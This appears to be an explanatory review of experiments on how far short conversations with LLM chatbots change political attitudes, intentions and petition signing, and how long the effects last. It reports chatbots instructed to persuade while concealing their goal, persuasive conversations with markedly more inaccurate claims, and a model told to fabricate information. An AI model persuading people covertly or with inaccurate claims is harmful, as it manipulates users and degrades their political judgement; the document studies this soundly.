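# Chatbot persuasion in short conversations: how far its effects on attitudes and behaviour generalise

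## What does it mean for a chatbot to persuade, and for the result to generalise?

Chatbot persuasion means using a written conversation with a computer program to change what a person thinks or does. Most of the programs that researchers now test are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can hold an open-ended conversation. Earlier chatbots followed a script, in which the user picked a question from a menu and got an answer that a person had written in advance. Political scientists and psychologists measure chatbots' influence with randomised experiments. They usually run these inside an online questionnaire with paid participants and call them survey experiments.

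In these experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes often shifts people's answers noticeably. It is harder to say whether it would do the same for people who never join paid surveys, or when people aren't paid to take part, and whether it would change what people go on to do. The answer depends a good deal on what the experiments measured.

### A typical experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure that is now close to standard. Each participant read one of ten stances on UK policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. They then texted with a randomly assigned partner: an AI model instructed to persuade them with information, a human persuader, or ChatGPT-4o, which discussed a neutral topic unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 6 turns (a turn is one message from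 the participant plus the reply) and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same stance again.

A rating like this records an attitude, meaning how favourably a person regards a policy, candidate, group or product. An intention is what a person says they will do. Behaviour is what the person then does, as a researcher observes it or as someone reports it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) separated intention from behaviour within a single questionnaire. After the chat, they measured intention by asking people whether they wished to sign a real petition. They counted as signers only those who then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

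The persuasive effect is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuasive chat}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison}}$$

Each $\bar{Y}$ is a group's mean rating after the conversation. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The group that talked to the persuasive chatbot ends at 57, and the group that had a neutral chat ends at 47. The effect is 57 − 47 = 10 points. The persuaded group moved by 12 points, but 2 of those would have occurred without the persuasion, perhaps because people reconsider a question when they see it again, or guess what the researchers hope for. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. Researchers usually also adjust for the rating people gave before the conversation, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did in *The levers of political persuasion with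 conversational AI*. This makes the estimate more precise without changing the effect being estimated.

The literature reports these effects in "percentage points", which is misleading because they are changes in the average score on a 0–100 scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. In a group of 100 people where anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the average can rise by 10 points in several ways. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, nobody changes sides. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, all 100 do. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety stay where they are, ten do.

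In the experiments with human persuaders, the AI's average effect was about 13 points, yet Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of the people who opposed the stance it argued for before the conversation supported it afterwards. These figures are compatible because the 48% describes only opponents and is a raw share, with nothing subtracted for opponents who would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat. For behaviour, however, a percentage-point effect is a change in the share of people who act. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their first petition study that conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, or about 13 extra signers per hundred participants.

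### Compared with what?

The measured effect of a conversation depends on what the comparison group did. The AI conversations that moved people by about 13 points relative to a neutral chat moved them 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers who tried to persuade by text, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The measured effect is also smaller when the comparison is a static message, a fixed text that does not respond to the reader. In 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points against a control group, and conversation with the same model added about 3 more. An experimenter would therefore report about 3 points as the effect of the conversational format and roughly 9 as the effect of the whole encounter.

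Control groups also differ between studies. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had their control group chat with an LLM about travel. Half of the study's twelve discussion topics concerned AI chatbots, so simply using one might have changed people's views, and the travel chat gave both groups that experience. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. An effect measured against a blank page includes any effect of talking with a chatbot at all, so it is a different quantity from one measured against a travel chat. The blank page is a suitable comparison if the concern is a campaign that might otherwise have sent nothing.

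In some experiments, every participant talks with a persuasive chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with the same one and randomised only what people learned about it beforehand. The control group, which saw no disclosure, moved by 12.6 points. Because this group also talked with the persuasive chatbot, the 12.6 corresponds to the 12 in the worked example, not the 10. The design suits the study's purpose of estimating the effect of disclosure, but comparing the 12.6 with effects measured against a neutral chat would not show which chatbot is more persuasive.

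### Four ways a result can fail to generalise

External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the experiment that produced it. It only makes sense relative to a target. Methodologists write the effect in the experiment and the effect in the target roughly like this:

$$\Delta = E_{P}\left[Y(T,c) - Y(T_0,c)\right] \qquad \Delta^{*} = E_{P^{*}}\left[Y^{*}(T^{*},c^{*}) - Y^{*}(T_0^{*},c^{*})\right]$$

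Here $E_P$ is an average over the people $P$, $Y$ is the outcome, $T$ is the persuasive treatment, $T_0$ is the comparison, and $c$ is the setting. The starred letters stand for the versions of interest, such as all voters, an election month, a chatbot that voters may ignore, and votes as the outcome. A result can fail to carry over because the people, the setting, the version of the treatment (including its comparison) or the outcome differs. It can also carry over in direction but not in size. The direction may be enough for a theory of persuasion, but a campaign working out its costs also needs the size.

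Differences between a sample and the public change the average effect only if the effect varies with the traits on which they differ. If a chatbot moved initial opponents by 15 points and initial supporters by 5, the average effect would be 13 points in a sample with 80% opponents and 9 points in a public with 40%. The gap would come entirely from the mix of opponents and supporters. Researchers who recorded each person's initial position could reweight the sample to recover the 9. Reweighting would not work if an unrecorded trait made people both more likely to join paid panels and easier to persuade.

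A change of setting is harder to adjust for, because the relevant feature usually doesn't vary within the experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of chat before the questionnaire would continue. They point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the outreach or leave sooner. None of the 1,500 participants had that choice until they had finished the required rounds, so there are no responses from people who did have it that an analyst could give more weight.

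The same experiment has the clearest example of how changing the treatment can change the effect. One group saw a prominent label saying that the content came from AI, and they moved by 13.1 points, almost the same as the group with no label. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which gave the stance it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. They moved by 6.3 points, which was 6.8 points less than with no disclosure, or 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are, used to compare effects across different scales). The chatbot was identical and all the participants came from the same pool in the same week of July 2026, so a different population does not explain why the effect fell by half. The choice of issues is also part of the treatment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 on which earlier participants had been relatively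 easy to persuade, so their results are weak evidence about topics where opinion is more stubborn.

The petition experiments measured two outcomes in the same people, attitudes and signatures, and the chatbot versions that shifted attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The same attitude measured later is also a different outcome, because an effect that is clear after ten minutes may have disappeared after a month.

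Two experiments rarely differ in only one respect, so a smaller effect in the second may not be due to its population. Readers tend to blame the population because the country is often in the title, whereas the wording of the control text is in an appendix. Differences between groups within a single experiment are also weaker evidence than they look. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, warns that a trait the researcher did not randomise may only be correlated with the real cause. If older participants are persuaded less, for example, the reason could be that they have firmer opinions or less practice with chatbots. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study a disclosure, which they can randomise, but not when they study nationality.

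### From scripted vaccine chatbots to LLMs

Two experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic show how easily this goes wrong. For *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Altay, Hacquin and colleagues randomly assigned 701 French participants in late December 2020 to either a scripted chatbot with 51 prepared answers about the vaccines or a 93-word text on how vaccines work. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the study, 145 of the 338 people in the chatbot group (43%) had positive attitudes before using it and 199 (59%) did afterwards, while the number who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 123 (36%) to 99 (29%). *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a statement from the French national research agency CNRS, reports that changes in the comparison group were negligible and that the chatbot group was younger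 and more educated than the public. One to two weeks later the two groups no longer differed. Altay and colleagues lean towards the view that the chatbot's gains lasted and that heavy media coverage brought everyone else up to the same level, but the result would be the same if the gains had quickly faded and the coverage had then raised both groups.

*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reports a May 2021 experiment that gave nearly the same information to 716 UK adults who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral. Half chose which four question-and-answer dialogues to read, and the other half read four that a computer picked at random. Afterwards, 167 of 357 people in the choice group still said no to vaccination, against 150 of 359 in the comparison group, so choosing brought no advantage. Because both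 groups read dialogues, this comparison measures only the effect of choosing them, but read alone it could be mistaken for evidence that a chatbot that had persuaded French participants failed with sceptical Britons.

The British result doesn't suggest that hesitant Britons were simply resistant to persuasion, because the share refusing fell from 53% to 44% across both groups, a drop at least as large as the French one. The difference between the studies' results is probably due to what their control groups read. The French control group read 93 words, while the British one read four dialogues of 200 to 500 words each, along with a statement of who the researchers were and why readers might trust them. But the studies also differed in population, date and interface (the British version had no chat window), so they can't show which difference was responsible. Brand and Stafford also didn't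 include a group that read nothing, so some of the British shift could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give milder ones next time. They think this unlikely because participants who had been against the vaccines moved less than neutral ones, whereas regression would make them move more. Both experiments measured attitudes and intentions, but neither tracked whether participants got vaccinated.

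With LLMs, participants can type any objection instead of choosing from a menu. The model writes a reply, and the researcher can instruct it to argue for whatever stance the experiment needs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that such dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and within a year the method had grown to UK experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. But using an LLM also makes the treatment much harder to reproduce exactly. Another team can rerun the 51 French answers word for word, but no two LLM conversations are alike, and companies revise their models without renaming them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the August 2024 release of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8.

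## How far does a short conversation move opinions, and how much of the change lasts?

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models, including both releases of GPT-4o. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had the models argue for stances on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fixed fee, but the persuasive conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes.

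On the main set of issues, the average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the stance beforehand, the average increase was 15.2 points. Part of that difference probably arises because someone who already rates a stance at 90 can rise by at most 10 points.

Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. A 200-word argument written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model added 2.94. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. In both cases, the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their own point figures for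 GPT-4o work out to 48%.

### Which features made a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to train it. Across all the models, ten times more computation was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The relationship was clearest among open models that the team had given identical conversational training (1.8 points). Among models that companies had trained in their own undisclosed ways, the increase was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, which is probably the same size. That difference is larger than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

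The two releases differ in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no detectable difference. In the other, they trained a separate model to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models that had started at 7.3, but only 0.6 to that of commercial models that had started at 9.8. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the second method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with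 the August 2024 GPT-4o.

The instructions given to the models made a difference of similar size. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The next-best instruction gained 1.4 points over the basic one. Two techniques with a good record among human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and trades personal experiences. This may reflect how language models carry out those techniques more than the techniques themselves.

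Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and others were trained on data that also included age, gender, party and other details. On average this added 0.4 points to a base of 8.5, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Personalisation was the weakest of the options in these data, though it is often what people who worry about persuasive AI have in mind.

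To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best options, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive based on the chatbot's features. People in those conversations moved 15.9 points relative to the control group, and those initially opposed moved 26.1.

These gains came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That is about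 seven false or mostly false claims per conversation in the most persuasive group, compared with about one overall.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

A 9-point effect is hard to judge without knowing how far a person could have moved opinions in the same chat window. In three later experiments on attitudes (a fourth measured charitable giving), Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with four groups of people. They told all the models to use facts and evidence, and the models' average effect was about 13 points.

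| Human persuaders | Their effect, against a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose which stances everyone would argue and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone competed for a top prize of £1,000 except the ordinary online workers, who could earn only a small bonus. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect, and the largest was a debater's, at 9.9 points.

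However, the format favoured fast typists. The conversations were between strangers and took place by text, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the debaters had used the tool for about eight hours, their effect rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from no improvement, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

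Slowing the AI down to about 55 words per message, with a wait of about 92 seconds before each one, closed the gap with the coached debaters. The slowed AI moved opinions 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI and as much as the debaters did (a difference of 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had almost the same number of turns as the unrestricted AI's, so the unrestricted AI's lead did not come from having more turns. A campaign that made its chatbot type at a human pace to pass for a volunteer would therefore lose most of the advantage over a very good human persuader.

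### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. They measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed AI about 12.

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions that they had assigned at random. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77 and a slope of 0.30 points per extra claim. As a rough check on what that slope implies, compare the 500 most persuasive conversations with the average one:

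$$0.30 \times (22.5 - 5.6) \approx 5.1 \text{ points}$$

The observed difference was 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 points, so extra claims could account for most of it. Both figures come from the same experiments, so this illustrates the slope but doesn't test it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

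These correlations may partly reflect other changes, because the researchers randomised instructions and typing speed rather than the number of claims itself. An instruction to use facts and evidence probably also makes a chatbot sound more confident and stay closer to the subject. Slowing the AI shortened its messages and added a long wait, as well as removing claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed words and claims together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but these are only two of the things that changed. The correlation in the *Levers* experiments also rests on eight instructions, and its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

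The results for the coached debaters don't fit well with the idea that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Coaching raised their output by 54%, from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, but did not clearly make them more persuasive. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as they were. Perhaps each human claim was more persuasive, or perhaps debaters bring something else to a conversation that makes up for having fewer facts.

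Participants' own ratings give some independent support to the idea that information was the main loss when the AI slowed down. Ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. However, people who have just changed their minds may conclude from this that the arguments were good.

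If claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a given person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. In that case accuracy would hardly matter, and there is some evidence that it doesn't matter much. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

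The *Levers* experiments are only weak evidence that campaigns gain nothing by encouraging false claims. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better test of the whole theory would fix the length and timing of the messages and randomise how many claims they contained and how many of those were true.

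### Experiments that found less

Other researchers have found smaller effects, or no advantage for conversation. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of 3,681 Americans, about half of them on immigration and half on the place of teachers' social and political views in the classroom (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions meant to draw out the person's own reasons for changing.

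Most versions moved attitudes by the equivalent of about 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. The motivational interview was usually the weakest version and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Neither tailoring nor direct conversation did detectably better than the generic message.

The gap between these effects and the 9.4 points in the UK is wider than it looks. Everyone in the American experiments heard arguments against their own position, so the closer comparison is with initial opponents in the UK, who moved by 15.2 points. Several differences in design could explain this:

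- The American topics were divisive and familiar. The UK issues numbered in the hundreds, and many were probably ones to which participants had given little thought.
- The American treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, compared with an average of nine minutes in the UK conversations.
- Argyle and colleagues used an earlier model. A change of release alone was worth 3.5 points in the UK, and an instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the simple order to persuade.

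No experiment has varied these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. But the weak result for motivational interviewing fits the claim-density account, because in that condition the model offered no new information or arguments of its own.

The American and British results on tailoring hardly disagree. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, and the British gain from personalisation was 0.4 points. The results on conversation seem to conflict more, because the American experiments should have detected a gain of 3 points. But if conversation multiplies the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount, an advantage of 48% on top of 2.5 to 4 points would be 1.2 to 1.9 points, which is around the limit of what those experiments could detect. The American estimates don't favour conversation, so they are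 still some evidence against an advantage for it, but they don't rule out a proportional one.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed GPT-4o to move Americans towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 811 people talked for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine with either this chatbot or a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint, which could be at most 3 points, by 0.39 points more than the neutral one did. Most people in both groups kept their original answer. Walter also instructed the neutral chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing views, so the comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect.

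The second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who earned $1 if they succeeded, and with a static text. Walter found no significant difference between the three, though the change was largest in the group that read the text. Walter reports in the abstract that all three reduced polarisation, but the change among people who talked with a human was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.14).

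Fewer than 300 people received each form of persuasion, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of the size found in the UK. It also lacked a group that received no persuasion. Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so participants' second answers were likely to drift somewhat towards the middle even without persuasion. The before-and-after changes therefore can't show how much persuasion took place.

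All three groups worked from the same list of arguments. The humans and the chatbot had the list to draw on, and the readers saw it in full. If a chatbot's advantage comes from producing more information than its rivals, as the claim-density account holds, giving everyone the same information should remove most of that advantage, so the tie is roughly what the account predicts.

Another of Walter's findings seems to contradict that account. In the AI conversations, each additional argument went with less movement towards the midpoint, while in the human conversations there was almost no relationship. He suggests that the chatbot kept adding arguments that told people nothing new. The cause could also run the other way, with participants who rejected the first few arguments being given more. The UK comparisons between instructions avoid this problem because the instructions were randomly assigned.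 Diminishing returns are still plausible. The later UK analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, which implies that going from 5 claims to 10 matters as much as going from 20 to 40.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 usable estimates from seven studies comparing models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The search covered studies up to May 2025. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so models and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The result doesn't measure how much either of them changed anyone's mind.

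In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, 6.8 points was a quarter of a standard deviation. By that conversion, the AI's lead in the expert-persuader experiments was about 0.3 standard deviations over ordinary online workers and about 0.17 over elite debaters. Both fall outside the interval from the meta-analysis. The obvious explanation is that the meta-analysis drew on a different kind of evidence. Seven of its 12 estimates come from single messages, where a model's speed is no advantage because a human author can take as long as necessary. Five of the 12 come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The outcomes also varied, from policy support to how effective people judged a message to be.

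Hölbling and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average of roughly zero probably describes few situations. When they analysed model, topic and format together, models did much better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. But they fitted this analysis to only 12 estimates and warn that it may have picked up noise. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of what older models could do with a short text, but the newer experiments are better evidence about current models in conversation.

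### How much of the change lasts

All the effects described so far come from answers people gave soon after the conversation. In the first of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. They found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another. The first set had an immediate effect of about 9 points, so a little over 3 points remained.

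The follow-up to the expert-persuader experiments covers a much longer period. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same stances again, about 69% of those who had taken part in the three attitude experiments. Among these people the AI's immediate effect had been 12.9 points, and it was now 1.9:

$$\frac{1.9}{12.9} \approx 0.15$$

Hackenburg and colleagues give the share as 14%, presumably from unrounded figures. The confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of the original, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. The team had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in analysing it than in the main experiments,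 although they used the same statistical models.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found much stronger evidence of lasting change. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of weakening two months later. For a while this was the best-known evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts, and it made lasting change seem typical.

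| Conversations | What people rated | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy dialogues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory they had named | 2 months | About 100% |
| *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o | Agreement with a UK policy stance | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Expert-persuader experiments, AI | Agreement with a UK policy stance | 5–10 months | About 15% |
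| Expert-persuader experiments, humans | Agreement with a UK policy stance | 5–10 months | About 5% |

These figures don't fit a single curve of decline very well. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues had not shrunk after two months, while the policy conversations had lost more than half of their effect after one. The difference in subject is a likely reason. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and a person who learns that a key piece of evidence is false may have no reason to return to the theory. Views on tax or immigration depend on values as well as facts, and people keep hearing arguments about them from both sides. The conspiracy dialogues also differed in that the participants were recruited as believers and the chatbot responded to the reasons they had given.

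The two sets of UK results don't match a constant rate of decay either. If 42% of an effect survived each month, the share left after five months would be

$$0.42^5 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%, and after ten months it would be close to nothing. The follow-up found about 15%. One possibility is that most of the change disappears in the first few weeks and a small remainder stays for much longer. Another is that the newer models, with more than 30 claims per conversation, left people with more that they could remember. Each set of experiments contacted people again only once, so neither can show the shape of its own decline.

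Two further problems complicate the longer follow-up. First, participants in the expert-persuader experiments had an average of about four conversations and could meet the same issue again in a later experiment, so the final rating may reflect more than one conversation about it. Second, nearly a third of participants did not return. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans remained after they adjusted for this dropout, but people who answer a survey ten months later may also be those who remember the first survey best.

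Follow-ups also help to separate real changes of opinion from attempts to please the researchers, which should fade once people have forgotten what the study was about. About a month after the Ukraine experiment, Walter contacted participants from an account with a different name, using a redesigned questionnaire with unrelated questions mixed in, so that it looked like a separate study. Seventy per cent took part, and the chatbot's effect was still statistically significant. That makes it unlikely that people had simply been telling him what he wanted to hear, though we can't tell from statistical significance alone how much of the effect remained.

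For most practical purposes, the number of points left matters more than the share of the effect that lasts. After ten months, a weak message that kept all of a 2-point effect would be about as useful as the AI conversations that kept 15% of a much larger one. The useful effect also depends on timing. A campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote might get most of the immediate effect, while one that reached them in the spring before an autumn election would have to plan on closer to 2 points or repeat the conversation.

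## Do the effects hold across countries and groups of people?

Nearly all the conversations described so far were with British or American participants. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. They also ran an experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They conclude that such conversations "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" in all three countries (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The direction of the effect was the same everywhere, but its size varied more than threefold between the elections.

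### Three elections and a ballot measure

Participants rated the two leading candidates on a single scale from 0 (strong preference for one) to 100 (strong preference for the other). They named the policy issue that mattered most to them (half of the Americans named a personal quality instead) and wrote a few lines about it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, which Lin and colleagues had randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates. The election experiments had no neutral chat, so the effect is the difference between the final ratings of people whose chatbots argued for different candidates.

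| Contest | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without a strong opinion | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps of about 10 points are for the standard chatbots, which were instructed to argue from facts. Each gap adds together two movements in opposite directions, each about 5 points from people's starting ratings. The 9.4 points in the UK *Levers* experiments measured one chatbot against a control group, so a single chatbot had roughly half as much effect in Canada and Poland as in the UK.

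The same pattern appeared when Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Talking with the pro-Harris chatbot instead of the pro-Trump one raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points. The equivalent increases were 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. The size of the effect depends partly on which candidates people can choose from. For Trzaskowski's opponent, Karol Nawrocki, it was 6.3 points when people chose from the full first-round list and 13.3 when they chose between the two men in a runoff.

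In the American experiment, the chatbots did more to win over opponents than to strengthen existing support for their own candidate, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the paper. However, people who talked with a chatbot on their own side rated themselves about 2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the opposing one. Most of that difference came from people who had not already rated themselves 100% likely to vote. The chatbots had different instructions about turnout for supporters and opponents, so the difference is weak evidence about which kind of voter is easier to mobilise.

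In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues did use a control chat for people with strong opinions. A chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points among 99 strong opponents, and one arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters.

More than a month after the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 84% responded. They report that about a third of the original effect remained. To get this figure, they related each person's change by the follow-up to their change straight after the conversation. That calculation can show a lasting effect even if the chatbot's effect has vanished. Suppose someone whose settled opinion is 60 carelessly answers 50 at first, then 60 after the chat, and 60 again a month later. The 10-point change seems to have lasted in full, although the chatbot did nothing. Adjusting for the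 first answer, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this problem.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. In that comparison, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained. This was less than 1 point and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The groups still differed by 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5) in the share intending to vote for Harris, but not in the share intending to vote for Trump. Overall, this is fairly weak evidence that the change lasted.

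### Why did Americans move less?

Before explaining the gap between countries, we need to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. Researchers check this with an interaction test, which asks whether an effect differs between two groups. For separate samples, it needs only the two effects and their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would vary from sample to sample. For Canada and the United States, this gives

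$$(10.05 - 2.88) \pm 1.96\sqrt{1.29^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 7.2 \pm 2.7$$

The interval runs from 4.5 to 9.8 points, so the two experiments did produce different effects.

People often infer that an effect differs between two places because it is statistically significant in one and not in the other, which can be badly misleading. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' likelihood of voting by 2.1 points (interval 1.1 to 3.2), which is significant. The pro-Carney chatbot raised Carney supporters' likelihood by 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7), which isn't. But the Canadian estimate is less precise, and the difference between the two effects is 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.1), so the data are compatible with chatbots mobilising Americans and Canadians equally.

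The effects on candidate preference in Canada and Poland are almost identical, but with samples of this size, the interval for the difference between them extends about 4 points in each direction. The similar estimates therefore don't establish that Canadians and Poles are equally persuadable.

The test shows that the effect in the American presidential election was smaller, but not why. Nationality is a poor explanation, because the largest gap, 22.7 points, was also among Americans. That figure comes only from Massachusetts and leaves out people with strong opinions, but even strong opponents of the ballot measure moved by 14.8 points. If the presidential effect was smaller because Americans in general resist chatbots, those opponents should have moved far less.

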